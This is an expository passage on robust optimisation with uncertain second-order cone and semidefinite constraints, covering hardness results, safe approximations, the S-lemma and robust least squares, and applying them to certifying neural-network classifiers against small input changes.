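# Robust optimisation with uncertain second-order cone and semidefinite constraints, and its use in certifying learned models

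## Uncertain constraints and why their worst case is hard to find

Robust optimisation is a branch of mathematical optimisation for problems whose data are uncertain. The modeller specifies a set of possible data, without assigning probabilities, and looks for a solution that satisfies every constraint for all data in the set. Engineers have used the method to design antennas, trusses and control systems. Machine learning researchers use the same mathematics to prove that a trained neural network's answer stays the same when its input changes slightly.

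Small errors in the data can make a solution badly violate its constraints. In *Robust Optimization*, Ben-Tal, El Ghaoui and Nemirovski examined one of the 410 constraints in PILOT4, a linear problem from the NETLIB library of test problems, assuming that its coefficients were accurate to 0.1%. At the solution a commercial solver had returned, errors of that size could violate the constraint by 450% of its right-hand side. When they drew the errors at random, 18% of the draws violated it by more than 150%. Terms in the tens of thousands nearly cancel in this constraint to give a right-hand side of about 23, so a 0.1% error in a single large term can exceed the entire right-hand side. PILOT4 was an extreme case, but in 13 of 90 NETLIB problems, errors of only 0.01% violated some constraint by more than 50%. Guarding against errors of 0.1% worsened the objective by less than 1% on every problem.

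Robust optimisation goes back to A. L. Soyster, who in 1973 studied linear problems in which each coefficient may lie anywhere in an interval. According to *Lectures on Robust Convex Optimization* (Nemirovski, 2012), other researchers ignored the idea for over two decades, until a revival around 1997. *Theory and applications of Robust Optimization* (Bertsimas, Brown and Caramanis, 2008) credits the revival to Laurent El Ghaoui and co-authors and to Aharon Ben-Tal and Arkadi Nemirovski, helped by faster computers and new interior-point algorithms for semidefinite problems. Much of the motivation came from robust control, where engineers want a controller that works for a range of physical systems. The founding paper for convex problems in general is *Robust Convex Optimization* (Ben-Tal and Nemirovski, 1998).

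### The robust counterpart

Write $x$ for the decision, $z$ for the uncertain data and $Z$ for the uncertainty set, which holds all the values that $z$ may take. The robust counterpart of a problem with constraints $f_i(x,z)\le 0$ is

$$\min_x\; c^\top x \quad\text{subject to}\quad f_i(x,z)\le 0\ \text{ for all } z\in Z,\quad i=1,\dots,m.$$

We can assume without loss of generality that the objective is certain. If it is uncertain, we minimise a new variable $t$ and add the constraint that the objective be at most $t$ for all $z\in Z$. We can also study one uncertain constraint at a time, because requiring each constraint to hold for all $z\in Z$ is the same as requiring them all to hold together for all $z\in Z$.

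A two-variable example shows what the requirement does. Suppose we want $x_1+x_2$ as large as possible, with both variables nonnegative, subject to

$$(1+z_1)\,x_1+(1+z_2)\,x_2\le 3 .$$

If $z_1=z_2=0$, the best total is 3, attained at $(1.5,\,1.5)$. Now let each $z_i$ lie anywhere between $-0.5$ and $0.5$. At $z=(0.5,\,0.5)$, the left side at that same point is 4.5, well over the limit of 3. The worst case of the left side over this box is $x_1+x_2+0.5(|x_1|+|x_2|)$, which reduces the best safe total to 2. If the uncertainty set is instead the disc of radius 0.5, the worst case is $x_1+x_2+0.5\sqrt{x_1^2+x_2^2}$, and the best safe total is about 2.22. The disc gives a higher total because it excludes the corners of the box, where both coefficients reach their extremes together. Choosing the uncertainty set is therefore a modelling decision, and most of the conservatism people complain about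 in robust solutions comes from this choice.

Ben-Tal, El Ghaoui and Nemirovski list the assumptions behind this formulation. The decision maker must choose $x$ before the data are known, is responsible for the consequences only when the data fall inside $Z$, and cannot tolerate any violation there. If some variables can be chosen after the data are known, the counterpart is stricter than necessary, which matters later when constructing approximations.

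In the example, infinitely many inequalities (one for each $z$) reduced to a single explicit one because the worst $z$ had a formula. This works very generally for linear constraints. As Nemirovski summarises it, the robust counterpart of a linear problem is tractable whenever the uncertainty set is, where "tractable" means roughly that an algorithm can solve the problem in time polynomial in its size.

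### Second-order cone and semidefinite constraints

The disc already produced a constraint that is no longer linear. It is a second-order cone constraint, which in general requires the Euclidean length of an affine expression to be at most another affine expression:

$$\|Ax+b\|_2\le c^\top x+d .$$

A semidefinite constraint, or linear matrix inequality, requires a symmetric matrix that is affine in the variables to have no negative eigenvalue:

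$$A_0+x_1A_1+\dots+x_nA_n\succeq 0 .$$

Both are families of linear inequalities in disguise. The length of a vector $u$ is the largest value of $w^\top u$ over all $w$ of length at most 1, so the cone constraint holds exactly when

$$w^\top(Ax+b)\le c^\top x+d\quad\text{for all } \|w\|_2\le 1 .$$

The matrix $A_0+\sum_i x_iA_i$ has no negative eigenvalue when $v^\top\big(A_0+\sum_i x_iA_i\big)v\ge 0$ for every vector $v$, and for each fixed $v$ this inequality is linear in $x$. For example, the matrix with diagonal entries $x_1,x_2$ and off-diagonal entries 1 gives the inequality $v_1^2x_1+2v_1v_2+v_2^2x_2\ge 0$ for every pair $(v_1,v_2)$. Together, these inequalities describe the curved region where $x_1x_2\ge 1$ and both variables are positive.

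With exact data, standard solvers handle both of these infinite families of constraints efficiently. Uncertain data add a second "for all". Den Hertog (2018), in *Is DRO the Only Approach for Optimization Problems with Convex Uncertainty?*, writes the uncertain cone constraint as an inequality that must hold for every $w$ in the unit ball and every $z$ in $Z$, with the product of $w$ and $z$ on its left side. Finding the worst $z$ for a fixed $w$ is a linear problem, and the worst $w$ for a fixed $z$ points along the vector whose length we are measuring. Searching over both at once is hard because a product of two unknowns is neither convex nor concave.

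### Convex and concave dependence on the data

Checking whether a given $x$ is robust means computing $\max_{z\in Z} f(x,z)$ and seeing whether it exceeds zero. How hard the maximum is to compute depends on the shape of $f$ as a function of $z$, not $x$.

If $f$ is concave in $z$, like an upturned bowl, any local peak over a convex set is the global one. Ben-Tal, den Hertog and Vial (2012), in *Deriving robust counterparts of nonlinear uncertain inequalities*, turned this into a general recipe. It uses two functions,

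$$\delta^*(v\,|\,Z)=\max_{z\in Z}v^\top z,\qquad f_*(v,x)=\inf_z\{v^\top z-f(x,z)\}.$$

The first depends only on the uncertainty set and the second only on the constraint, so one can work them out separately and combine them freely. For every $v$ and every $z\in Z$,

$$f(x,z)\;\le\; v^\top z-f_*(v,x)\;\le\;\delta^*(v\,|\,Z)-f_*(v,x).$$

The middle expression is a plane that lies above $f$, and the right-hand side is the highest point of that plane over $Z$. When $f$ is concave in $z$, and under a mild regularity condition, the best such plane touches the true maximum. Then $x$ is robust if and only if some $v$ satisfies

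$$\delta^*(v\,|\,Z)-f_*(v,x)\le 0 .$$

The reformulation replaces "for all $z$" with "there exists a $v$", so a solver can treat $v$ as one more variable. In the two-variable example, $v$ must equal $x$, and $\delta^*(x\,|\,Z)$ is $0.5(|x_1|+|x_2|)$ for the box and $0.5\|x\|_2$ for the disc, as before.

The chain of inequalities does not use concavity, so, as Ben-Tal and colleagues point out, any $x$ that satisfies the final condition is robust even without it. But the condition can be useless. A Euclidean norm grows without limit in some direction of $z$, so no plane lies above it everywhere, $f_*$ is minus infinity, and no $x$ satisfies the condition.

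In an uncertain second-order cone constraint, the left side $\|A(z)x+b(z)\|_2$ is convex in $z$ whenever $A$ and $b$ are affine in $z$. The same holds for a semidefinite constraint, where the quantity to maximise is the largest eigenvalue of the negated matrix. A convex function attains its maximum over a box at a corner, but many corners can be local maxima without being the global one. For example, $|z+0.1|$ on the interval from $-1$ to $1$ has two local maxima, 0.9 at the left end and 1.1 at the right. A box in 50 dimensions has more than $10^{15}$ corners.

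### How hard the worst case is

A reduction from MAXCUT proves that the worst case is hard to find. The number of corners alone doesn't prove this, because an algorithm might not have to visit them all. MAXCUT is the problem of splitting a graph's vertices into two groups so that as many edges as possible run between the groups. It is NP-hard, so a polynomial-time algorithm for it would give one for every problem in the class NP, and almost nobody expects such an algorithm to exist.

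Ben-Tal and Nemirovski, in *Selected Topics in Robust Convex Optimization*, give the result for an uncertain sum of absolute values,

$$\sum_i |a_i^\top x-b_i|\le t\quad\text{for all } b \text{ in the unit box},$$

and state that it is NP-hard even to approximate the optimal value within a constant factor close enough to 1. As printed, the example needs a repair. Each $b_i$ appears in one term only, so each term reaches its own maximum $|a_i^\top x|+1$ independently of the others, and the worst case is easy. The difficulty enters when several terms share the same data. Take a graph with edge set $E$, give each vertex $i$ a number $z_i$ between $-1$ and $1$, and ask for

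$$\max_{z\in[-1,1]^n}\ \sum_{(i,j)\in E}|z_i-z_j| .$$

The sum is convex in $z$, so some corner of the box attains the maximum. At a corner every $z_i$ is $1$ or $-1$, which splits the vertices into two groups. An edge between the groups contributes 2 and an edge inside a group contributes 0. The maximum is twice the number of edges in the largest cut, so checking whether the sum is at most $t$ for all data means checking whether every cut has at most $t/2$ edges. For a triangle, the largest cut has two edges, so the worst case is 4.

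Squaring the terms instead of taking absolute values gives the same conclusion for the Euclidean norm, because $\sum_{(i,j)\in E}(z_i-z_j)^2$ is four times the cut at every corner. So a second-order cone constraint whose data range over a box can encode MAXCUT. The University of Michigan's teaching notes, *Robust optimization*, describe this maximisation as intractable even approximately. That is true for approximations close to exact, but cruder ones are tractable.

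The general picture, as Bertsimas and colleagues and Ben-Tal and Nemirovski (2002), in *Robust optimization*, report it, depends on the constraint and the uncertainty set together:

| Constraint | $Z$ spanned by a short list of scenarios | $Z$ a single ellipsoid | $Z$ a box or other polyhedron given by inequalities |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | tractable | tractable | tractable |
| Second-order cone | tractable | tractable | NP-hard in general |
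| Semidefinite | tractable | NP-hard in general | NP-hard in general |

A scenario set is easy to handle because one can impose the constraint at each listed point. The same approach quickly becomes impractical for a box, which has $2^n$ corners even though $2n$ inequalities describe it. A single ellipsoid is easy for second-order cone constraints because of the S-lemma, a theorem about pairs of quadratic inequalities, but the lemma does not cover the intersection of two ellipsoids. Uncertain semidefinite constraints are hard in general, but some with special structure have exact tractable forms. Nemirovski nevertheless calls tractability for both cone types a "rare commodity".

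### Safe approximations and their tightness

When the exact counterpart is intractable, the usual approach is to replace it with a safe approximation, which is a tractable constraint whose every solution also satisfies the original robust constraint. In practice, one computes an upper bound on the worst case and requires that bound to be at most zero. Because the bound can exceed the true worst case, the approximation may reject a solution that satisfies the robust constraint, but it never accepts one that violates it. Testing the constraint at a thousand sampled values of $z$ can produce the opposite error. The sample gives only a lower bound on the worst case, so the test can accept a solution that violates the constraint at an untested value.

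A constraint that rejected everything would also be safe, so one needs a measure of how much an approximation gives away. Comparing objective values is awkward, since the loss depends on the rest of the problem. The standard measure enlarges the uncertainty set instead. Let $z^0$ be the nominal data and let $\Delta$ be a set of perturbations that contains zero. For each perturbation level $\rho\ge 0$ put

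$$Z_\rho=z^0+\rho\,\Delta ,$$

and let $Y_\rho$ be the set of decisions that satisfy the constraint for all $z\in Z_\rho$. As $\rho$ grows there is more to guard against, so $Y_\rho$ shrinks. Let $\hat Y_\rho$ be the set of decisions that the approximation accepts at level $\rho$. In the definition of Ben-Tal and Nemirovski's *Selected Topics*, the approximation is tight within a factor $\vartheta\ge 1$ if

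$$Y_{\vartheta\rho}\;\subset\;\hat Y_\rho\;\subset\;Y_\rho\qquad\text{for all }\rho\ge 0 .$$

The right-hand inclusion makes the approximation safe. The left-hand inclusion limits how conservative it is, because any decision the approximation rejects at level $\rho$ fails once the perturbations are $\vartheta$ times as large. The smallest such $\vartheta$ is the tightness factor, and a factor of 1 means the approximation is exact.

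The triangle is small enough to work out by hand. With the data in the box of half-width $\rho$, the constraint requires $t\ge 4\rho$. A simple upper bound takes each of the three terms at its own maximum, $2\rho$, even though they cannot all reach it at once, and so requires $t\ge 6\rho$. At $\rho=1$, $t=5$ satisfies the constraint but not the simple bound. If the box is enlarged by a factor of 1.5, the true worst case rises to 6 and $t=5$ violates the constraint too. The tightness factor is 1.5. For any graph, it is the number of edges divided by the size of the largest cut, and it never exceeds 2 because every graph has a cut containing at least half its edges. A simple approximation can therefore have a guaranteed factor even though the problem is hard, since the hardness result only rules out factors close to 1.

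We can also derive the lazy bound by writing the sum as a linear problem, with an auxiliary variable $y_{ij}\ge|z_i-z_j|$ for each edge and the requirement $\sum y_{ij}\le t$. If we choose the $y_{ij}$ before the data are known, each must be at least the largest possible value of $|z_i-z_j|$, which gives the lazy bound. If each $y_{ij}$ can depend on the data in any way, we recover the exact problem, which is as hard as before. Much of the later work on approximations concerns methods between these two extremes.

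Ben-Tal and Nemirovski argue in their 2002 survey that users usually know the level of perturbation only up to a factor of order 1, so a constant tightness factor $\vartheta$ is no worse than the imprecision already in the model. This seems right for manufacturing tolerances. It is less persuasive when the level is fixed exactly, as in a benchmark for image classifiers, because a factor of 1.5 can then decide whether an input counts as protected.

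### The same question for a trained model

A classifier computes a score for each class and answers with the highest. Fix an input $x_0$ that it classifies correctly, a set $\Delta$ of allowed changes to that input, and one rival class. The model's answer is safe from this rival if

$$s_{\text{rival}}(x_0+\delta)-s_{\text{true}}(x_0+\delta)<0\quad\text{for all }\delta\in\Delta .$$

This is an uncertain constraint in which the change $\delta$ is the uncertain data, $\Delta$ is the uncertainty set, and the largest value of the left side is the worst-case margin. The trained model's weights are constants, so the only thing to optimise is the worst case. During training, the weights are decision variables too. A negative upper bound on the worst-case margin is a certificate that no allowed change lets this rival win, but a positive bound is inconclusive.

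Most of the theory concerns networks built from ReLU units, which return their input when it is positive and zero otherwise. Since $|u|=\mathrm{ReLU}(u)+\mathrm{ReLU}(-u)$, the function $\sum_{(i,j)\in E}|z_i-z_j|-t$ from the graph example is a ReLU network with one hidden layer and two units per edge. Checking the uncertain constraint in that example therefore means verifying that this network's output never rises above zero on the box, which is equivalent to proving that no cut has more than $t/2$ edges.

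*Reluplex* (Katz, Barrett and colleagues, 2017) proved that deciding whether any input to a ReLU network violates a given property is NP-complete, even for simple properties. The property holds if no such input exists. A companion paper, *Towards Proving the Adversarial Robustness of Deep Neural Networks* (2017), notes that the result covers robustness to small input changes, because linear constraints on the network's inputs and outputs can express it. The problem is hard because each unit can be on or off. Once every unit's state is fixed, the network is linear and the check is easy, but $n$ units allow up to $2^n$ combinations.

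NP-completeness concerns the worst instances, and particular networks can be much easier. Katz and colleagues tested their solver on 45 networks from a prototype collision-avoidance system for aircraft, each with 300 ReLU units and so, in principle, about $10^{90}$ on-or-off combinations. The solver starts with the linear part of the problem, without the on-or-off conditions, and uses the bounds it derives along the way to show that many units can only be on, or only off. It proved several properties of these networks, which were about ten times larger than any that earlier exact methods could handle, but still far smaller than an ordinary image classifier.

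Worst cases can be hard to find even for networks with few inputs. *Parameterized Hardness of Zonotope Containment and Neural Network Verification* (Froese, Grillo and colleagues, 2025) shows that listing all the regions on which a network is linear takes time of order $n^{(\ell-1)d}$, up to polynomial factors, for $\ell$ layers of width $n$ and $d$ inputs. It also shows that, under a standard conjecture in complexity theory, no algorithm can do essentially better, so the number of inputs cannot be removed from the exponent. The paper also makes the link to cone constraints explicit. A zonotope is the image of a box under a linear map, so finding its longest vector is the worst-case problem of a second-order cone constraint with box data. This problem is a special case of computing how sensitive a two-layer ReLU network can be to its input.

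The worst case is harder to approximate for networks than for cone constraints. For the sum over a graph, even the crude bound stayed within a factor of 2. Froese and colleagues prove that approximating the maximum of a ReLU network within any multiplicative factor is NP-hard, even with a single hidden layer. The graph example only adds absolute values, whereas a general network also subtracts, so large terms can cancel and leave a maximum of zero or slightly more. Unless P equals NP, no polynomial-time bound on the output of ReLU networks can guarantee the same factor for all of them, so anyone who uses such a bound has to check how loose it is on their particular network.

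## Cases in which the worst case can be computed exactly

An approximation may reject good decisions, so we should first check whether an uncertain constraint needs one. A few combinations of constraint and uncertainty set have exact reformulations that standard solvers can handle. We can test a constraint by writing it so that its entries are affine in the data $z$ and then answering these questions in order.

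1. Does the uncertainty set consist of a short list of scenarios, perhaps with all their weighted averages? If so, impose the constraint at each scenario.
2. With $x$ fixed, is the constraint a single linear inequality in $z$? If so, duality gives an exact form for nearly every convex set that one can describe efficiently.
3. Is it a second-order cone constraint whose left-side data fill one ellipsoid, while the data on the right vary separately? If so, the S-lemma turns it into a linear matrix inequality.
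4. Is it a semidefinite constraint whose uncertain part is a single matrix, limited only in its largest singular value? The S-lemma works here too.

If every answer is no, the constraint most likely belongs to an NP-hard class. The main exception is a cone constraint whose two sides share one uncertainty ellipsoid, which is tractable but takes more work.

### Scenarios and linear constraints

Enforcing the constraint at each scenario also enforces it at every weighted average of the scenarios, because a convex function of the data is never larger at an average than at the worst scenario.

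For linear constraints, suppose we need $a_0(x)+a(x)^\top z\le 0$ for all $z$ in the set $Z=\{z: Pz+p\in K\}$. Here $K$ may be the nonnegative vectors, a product of second-order cones, or the symmetric matrices with no negative eigenvalue. Ben-Tal and Nemirovski show that $x$ is robust exactly when some $w\in K$ satisfies

$$P^\top w=-a(x),\qquad p^\top w\le -a_0(x).$$

The conditions on $w$ imply the constraint for every $z\in Z$. Any two members of the same cone $K$ have a nonnegative inner product, so $0\le w^\top(Pz+p)=-a(x)^\top z+p^\top w$, and hence $a(x)^\top z\le p^\top w\le -a_0(x)$. The converse follows from conic duality, though for the second-order and semidefinite cones it also requires some $z$ strictly inside the set. The conditions on $w$ are linear apart from membership in $K$, so a polyhedral uncertainty set leads to a linear problem, an ellipsoid to a second-order cone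 problem, and a set defined by matrix inequalities to a semidefinite problem.

The result also covers some uncertainty sets that look combinatorial. Bertsimas and colleagues describe a model by Bertsimas and Sim in which each coefficient has its own interval, but at most $\Gamma$ coefficients differ from their nominal values at once. Finding the worst case means choosing which $\Gamma$ coefficients deviate, yet the natural linear relaxation of that choice is exact, and the robust problem stays linear. If the errors are independent and symmetric, a solution protected against any 30 deviations among 100 coefficients violates the constraint with probability at most $e^{-30^2/200}$, or about 1.1%.

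### The worst-case margin of a linear classifier

A linear classifier gives each class a score that is affine in the input, so the margin of a rival class over the true class is also affine. An input change $\delta$ adds $w^\top\delta$ to this margin, where $w$ is the rival class's weight vector minus the true class's. For $w=(3,4)$ and changes of Euclidean norm at most $\varepsilon$, the worst change is $\delta=\varepsilon\,(0.6,\,0.8)$, which points along $w$ and raises the margin by $5\varepsilon$. In the maximum norm, both coordinates can change by $\varepsilon$ at once, so the worst change is $\varepsilon\,(1,1)$, which raises the margin by $7\varepsilon$. If $\varepsilon$ limits the sum of the absolute changes instead, the worst change is entirely in the coordinate with the larger weight and raises the margin by $4\varepsilon$.

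If the margin at the original input is $-1$, this rival cannot win while $\varepsilon$ is below 0.2 in the Euclidean norm or about 0.143 in the maximum norm. Both thresholds are exact, because just above either one the worst change makes the rival win. A linear model therefore has none of the inconclusive inputs that approximate bounds produce.

In general, the largest value of $w^\top\delta$ over changes $\delta$ of size at most $\varepsilon$ is $\varepsilon$ times the dual norm of $w$, which is the largest value over changes of size 1. The Euclidean norm is its own dual, and the dual of the maximum norm is the sum of absolute values. The gap between these two dual norms grows with dimension. For an image of 784 pixels with equal weights, the worst maximum-norm change of size $\varepsilon$ makes $w^\top\delta$ 28 times as large as the worst Euclidean change of the same size does, so values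 of $\varepsilon$ quoted for different norms are not comparable.

### The S-lemma

For cone constraints, the main tool is the S-lemma. Let $f$ and $g$ be quadratic, not necessarily convex, and ask whether $f(z)\ge 0$ wherever $g(z)\le 0$. If some $\lambda\ge 0$ satisfies

$$f(z)+\lambda g(z)\ge 0\quad\text{for all } z,$$

then the answer is yes, because $g(z)\le 0$ gives $f(z)\ge-\lambda g(z)\ge 0$. The S-lemma is the converse. If $g(\bar z)<0$ for at least one point $\bar z$, then such a $\lambda$ exists whenever the implication holds. This is useful because a quadratic function is nonnegative everywhere exactly when the symmetric matrix of its coefficients has no negative eigenvalue. A statement about all points of a region becomes a linear matrix inequality with one extra variable.

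Pólik and Terlaky (2007), in *A Survey of the S-Lemma*, trace the idea to a 1937 theorem by Finsler and to Lur'e and Postnikov's work in the 1940s on the stability of control systems. Yakubovich proved the lemma in 1971. The "S" stands for stability and comes from the name of an auxiliary matrix in that earlier work.

The converse is surprising, since results like this normally require convex functions. Yakubovich's proof uses a result of Dines. Suppose first that $f$ and $g$ have only second-degree terms. Dines had proved that the points $(f(z),g(z))$, taken over all $z$, then form a convex set in the plane, even if $f$ and $g$ are not convex. If the implication holds, this set does not meet the region where $f<0$ and $g\le 0$, which is also convex. A line therefore separates the two sets, and its coefficients give $\lambda$. The point $\bar z$ rules out a line that puts no weight on $f$.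 If the quadratics also have linear and constant terms, an extra variable brings every term up to second degree.

Without the condition on $\bar z$, the result can fail. Jeyakumar and Li (2013), in *Trust-Region Problems with Linear Inequality Constraints*, give the example $f(z)=z$ and $g(z)=z^2$. The only point with $g\le 0$ is $z=0$, where $f$ is zero, so the implication holds. But $z+\lambda z^2$ has minimum $-1/(4\lambda)$, so no $\lambda$ works, although the minimum approaches zero as $\lambda$ grows. An uncertainty ball of positive radius always satisfies the condition, because its centre can serve as $\bar z$.

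### From the lemma to a matrix inequality

Consider a second-order cone constraint whose left-side data fill an ellipsoid and whose right-side data vary independently. Let $\tau$ be a new variable, and require the right side to be at least $\tau$ for all of its own data. That is an uncertain linear constraint, which duality handles. What remains is

$$\|p+\rho P\zeta\|_2\le\tau\quad\text{for all }\|\zeta\|_2\le 1,$$

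where $p$ is the nominal vector on the left, the columns of $P$ give the effect of each data component, and $\rho$ is the perturbation level. Both $p$ and $P$ are affine in $x$. An ellipsoid is a stretched ball, and $P$ absorbs the stretching. For $\tau>0$, the derivation has four steps.

1. Square both sides and divide by $\tau$. The constraint becomes $\tau-\tfrac1\tau\|p+\rho P\zeta\|_2^2\ge 0$ whenever $\zeta^\top\zeta-1\le 0$, so one quadratic inequality must imply another.
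2. Apply the S-lemma with $\bar z=0$. The implication holds exactly when some $\lambda\ge 0$ satisfies
$$\tau-\tfrac1\tau\|p+\rho P\zeta\|_2^2-\lambda(1-\zeta^\top\zeta)\ge 0\quad\text{for all }\zeta .$$
3. Collect the terms as a quadratic form in the vector $(1,\zeta)$. The condition becomes
$$\begin{pmatrix}\tau-\lambda&0\\0&\lambda I\end{pmatrix}-\frac1\tau\begin{pmatrix}p^\top\\ \rho P^\top\end{pmatrix}\begin{pmatrix}p&\rho P\end{pmatrix}\succeq 0 .$$
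4. Remove the products of unknowns with the Schur complement, a standard identity by which $M-\tfrac1\tau B^\top B\succeq 0$ holds exactly when the larger matrix with blocks $M$, $B^\top$, $B$ and $\tau I$ has no negative eigenvalue. The result is
$$\begin{pmatrix}\tau-\lambda&0&p^\top\\0&\lambda I&\rho P^\top\\p&\rho P&\tau I\end{pmatrix}\succeq 0 .$$

Every entry is now affine in $x$, $\tau$ and $\lambda$ together, so a semidefinite solver can choose all three at once. As a check, take $p=3$, $P=1$ and $\rho=1$, where the left side is $|3+\zeta|$ and its worst value is 4. The matrix inequality reduces to $\tau\ge 9/(\tau-\lambda)+1/\lambda$. At $\tau=4$ and $\lambda=1$ both sides equal 4, and for any smaller $\tau$ no $\lambda$ satisfies the inequality.

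*Robust Solutions of Uncertain Quadratic and Conic-Quadratic Problems* (Ben-Tal, Nemirovski and Roos, 2002) treats the convex quadratic constraint $x^\top A^\top Ax\le 2b^\top x+c$ in the same way. Here $A$, $b$ and $c$ may all depend on the same perturbation vector in an ellipsoid, because the right side is not squared.

When the two sides of a second-order cone constraint share an ellipsoid, squaring gives $(q+r^\top\zeta)^2$ on the right, where $q$ and $r$ depend on $x$. The S-lemma can still be used to check any given $x$, but its matrix now contains the squares of $q$ and $r$, so it is no longer affine in $x$. *SDP reformulation for robust optimization problems based on nonconvex QP duality* (Nishimura, Hayashi and Fukushima, 2009) reports that it was long unknown whether an exact semidefinite form existed. Ben-Tal, El Ghaoui and Nemirovski then pointed out that one follows from results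 by Hildebrand. Nishimura and colleagues give a form that takes much less computation and is always safe. It is also exact if a certain matrix is positive definite at the solution, which the user can check after solving.

### What a second quadratic breaks

Suppose two inequalities, $g_1(z)\le 0$ and $g_2(z)\le 0$, define the uncertainty set. If $f+\lambda_1g_1+\lambda_2g_2$ is nonnegative everywhere for some $\lambda_1,\lambda_2\ge 0$, then $f$ is nonnegative on the set, so the method remains safe. The converse can fail because the set of points $(f(z),g_1(z),g_2(z))$ is generally not convex.

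An example by Jeyakumar and Li needs only one variable. Let $f(z)=z-z^2$, and restrict $z$ by $z^2-1\le 0$ and $-z\le 0$, a linear inequality being a special case of a quadratic one. The set is the interval from 0 to 1, where the smallest value of $f$ is 0. The combined function is

$$f+\lambda_1g_1+\lambda_2g_2=(\lambda_1-1)z^2+(1-\lambda_2)z-\lambda_1 .$$

It has a finite minimum only if $\lambda_1>1$, or if $\lambda_1=\lambda_2=1$, and that minimum is at most $-1$. The best provable bound is therefore $-1$, although the true value is 0. The plot shows that this gap arises because the end points $z=0$ and $z=1$ give $(0,-1,0)$ and $(0,0,-1)$, but no $z$ gives a point at or below their midpoint in all three coordinates.

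The loss in this example comes from how we described the interval. The single inequality $z^2-z\le 0$ describes the same set, and with it the S-lemma gives the exact answer at $\lambda=1$. So a description with one quadratic is worth looking for before accepting a looser bound. A box in several dimensions has no such description, and the intersection of several ellipsoids generally has none either.

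The bound can remain exact when there are extra constraints. For a ball cut by linear inequalities, Jeyakumar and Li prove that the combined bound is exact if the smallest eigenvalue of the quadratic part of $f$ has multiplicity greater than the number of linearly independent inequalities. The example fails this condition because the eigenvalue has multiplicity one and there is one inequality. *Polyak's convexity theorem, Yuan's lemma and S-lemma* (2021) extends the S-lemma to several purely quadratic forms, provided that three forms generate all of them and some combination of those three is positive definite. Typical uncertainty sets with many inequalities do not satisfy these conditions, so Bertsimas and colleagues regard the S-lemma as roughly the limit of what one can solve exactly.

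### Semidefinite constraints with one uncertain block

A semidefinite constraint is harder than a cone constraint even when a single ellipsoid contains the data. Suppose the matrix is $A_0+\sum_i\zeta_iA_i$ with $\|\zeta\|_2\le 1$. For a fixed vector $v$, the worst value of $v^\top\big(A_0+\sum_i\zeta_iA_i\big)v$ is

$$v^\top A_0v-\sqrt{\textstyle\sum_i(v^\top A_iv)^2}.$$

The terms under the root have degree four in $v$, and the S-lemma covers only degree two.

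The degree drops if the uncertain data form one matrix $\Delta$ that enters the constraint as

$$A_0+L^\top\Delta R+R^\top\Delta^\top L\succeq 0\quad\text{for all }\|\Delta\|\le\rho .$$

Here $\|\Delta\|$ is the largest singular value, the most by which $\Delta$ can stretch a vector. The block is unstructured, meaning that its entries may take any values within this limit. The matrix $L$ is fixed and nonzero, while $A_0$ and $R$ may be affine in $x$. For a fixed $v$, put $\eta=\Delta^\top Lv$. As $\Delta$ varies, $\eta$ takes every value of length at most $\rho\|Lv\|_2$, so the constraint becomes

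$$v^\top A_0v+2\eta^\top Rv\ge 0\quad\text{whenever}\quad \eta^\top\eta-\rho^2v^\top L^\top Lv\le 0 .$$

This is again one quadratic inequality implying another, now in the variables $v$ and $\eta$ together. By the S-lemma, it holds exactly when some $\lambda\ge 0$ satisfies

$$\begin{pmatrix}A_0-\lambda\rho^2L^\top L&R^\top\\R&\lambda I\end{pmatrix}\succeq 0 .$$

Ben-Tal and Nemirovski note that such blocks are typical in robust control, where $\Delta$ represents unknown dynamics. Truss design with an ellipsoid of uncertain loads also has an exact form after rescaling, because the load vector enters as a single-column block, whose largest singular value is its length. With two or more independent blocks, the S-lemma would have to handle a second quadratic constraint, and the result is generally no longer exact.

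### Robust least squares

Least squares looks for the $x$ that makes the residual $\|Ax-b\|_2$ as small as possible. Suppose the entries of $A$ and $b$ contain errors $\Delta A$ and $\Delta b$ whose joint Frobenius norm, the root of the sum of all their squares, is at most $\rho$. This is a ball, so the S-lemma applies, but here a direct argument gives a formula. The errors add the vector $\Delta A\,x-\Delta b$ to the residual. Its length is at most $\rho\sqrt{\|x\|_2^2+1}$, and it can point in any direction, including along the nominal residual. Therefore

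$$\max_{\|(\Delta A,\Delta b)\|_F\le\rho}\|(A+\Delta A)x-(b+\Delta b)\|_2=\|Ax-b\|_2+\rho\sqrt{\|x\|_2^2+1}.$$

When $A$ is the $2\times2$ identity, $x=(1,1)$, $b=(1,0)$ and $\rho=0.1$, the nominal residual is $(0,1)$, which has length 1, and the worst-case residual has length $1+0.1\sqrt3\approx 1.173$. The worst-case error in the data changes only the second equation, raising both coefficients by about 0.058 and lowering $b_2$ by the same amount.

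El Ghaoui and Lebret (1997), in *Robust Solutions to Least-Squares Problems with Uncertain Data*, minimise this worst residual by second-order cone programming, at a cost similar to one singular value decomposition of $A$. They also interpret the method as Tikhonov regularisation, the standard practice of penalising large $x$ to stabilise the fit. To see the connection, set the gradient of the worst residual to zero. If $Ax\ne b$ at the solution, this gives

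$$(A^\top A+\mu I)\,x=A^\top b,\qquad \mu=\frac{\rho\,\|Ax-b\|_2}{\sqrt{\|x\|_2^2+1}} .$$

This is the usual regularised equation, except that the error level $\rho$ determines the penalty $\mu$, which people otherwise tune by trial and error. Large entries of $x$ can make the worst-case residual large because they multiply the errors in $A$. For example, let $A$ be diagonal with entries 1 and 0.01, and let $b=(1,1)$. The exact solution $(1,100)$ has zero nominal residual, but its worst-case residual at $\rho=0.1$ is about 10. The point $(1,0)$ has a nominal residual of 1 and a worst-case residual of 1.14.

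The uncertainty set can also include further constraints on the errors, such as linear limits on combinations of them. The error in each row of $A$ and $b$ enters the squared residual in the same way, so the multiplicity of the relevant eigenvalue is at least the number of rows. Jeyakumar and Li's condition therefore holds whenever there are more rows than independent linear limits, as long as some error satisfies all the limits strictly. With 100 measurements, the semidefinite form remains exact for up to 99 independent limits.

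An exact worst case does not guarantee good average performance. *Robust Least Squares Methods Under Bounded Data Uncertainties* (2013) points out that these methods usually give unsatisfactory results on average. The formula suggests that this is because the worst error matrix is concentrated in a single direction and aligned with the residual, whereas random errors spread out. With 20 unknowns, a randomly oriented error of the same Frobenius norm typically shifts the residual about $\sqrt{21}\approx4.6$ times less, and rarely in the worst direction. The method makes more sense when a single large failure would do serious harm than when only average accuracy matters.

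### Exact and hard combinations

In the table, "hard" means NP-hard in general.

| Constraint | Short list of scenarios | One ellipsoid or norm ball | Box or several ellipsoids |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | exact, one copy per scenario | exact, by duality | exact, by duality |
| Convex quadratic | exact, one copy per scenario | exact for an ellipsoid, by the S-lemma | hard |
| Second-order cone, separate data on each side | exact, one copy per scenario | exact for an ellipsoid on the left, by the S-lemma | hard if the set is on the left |
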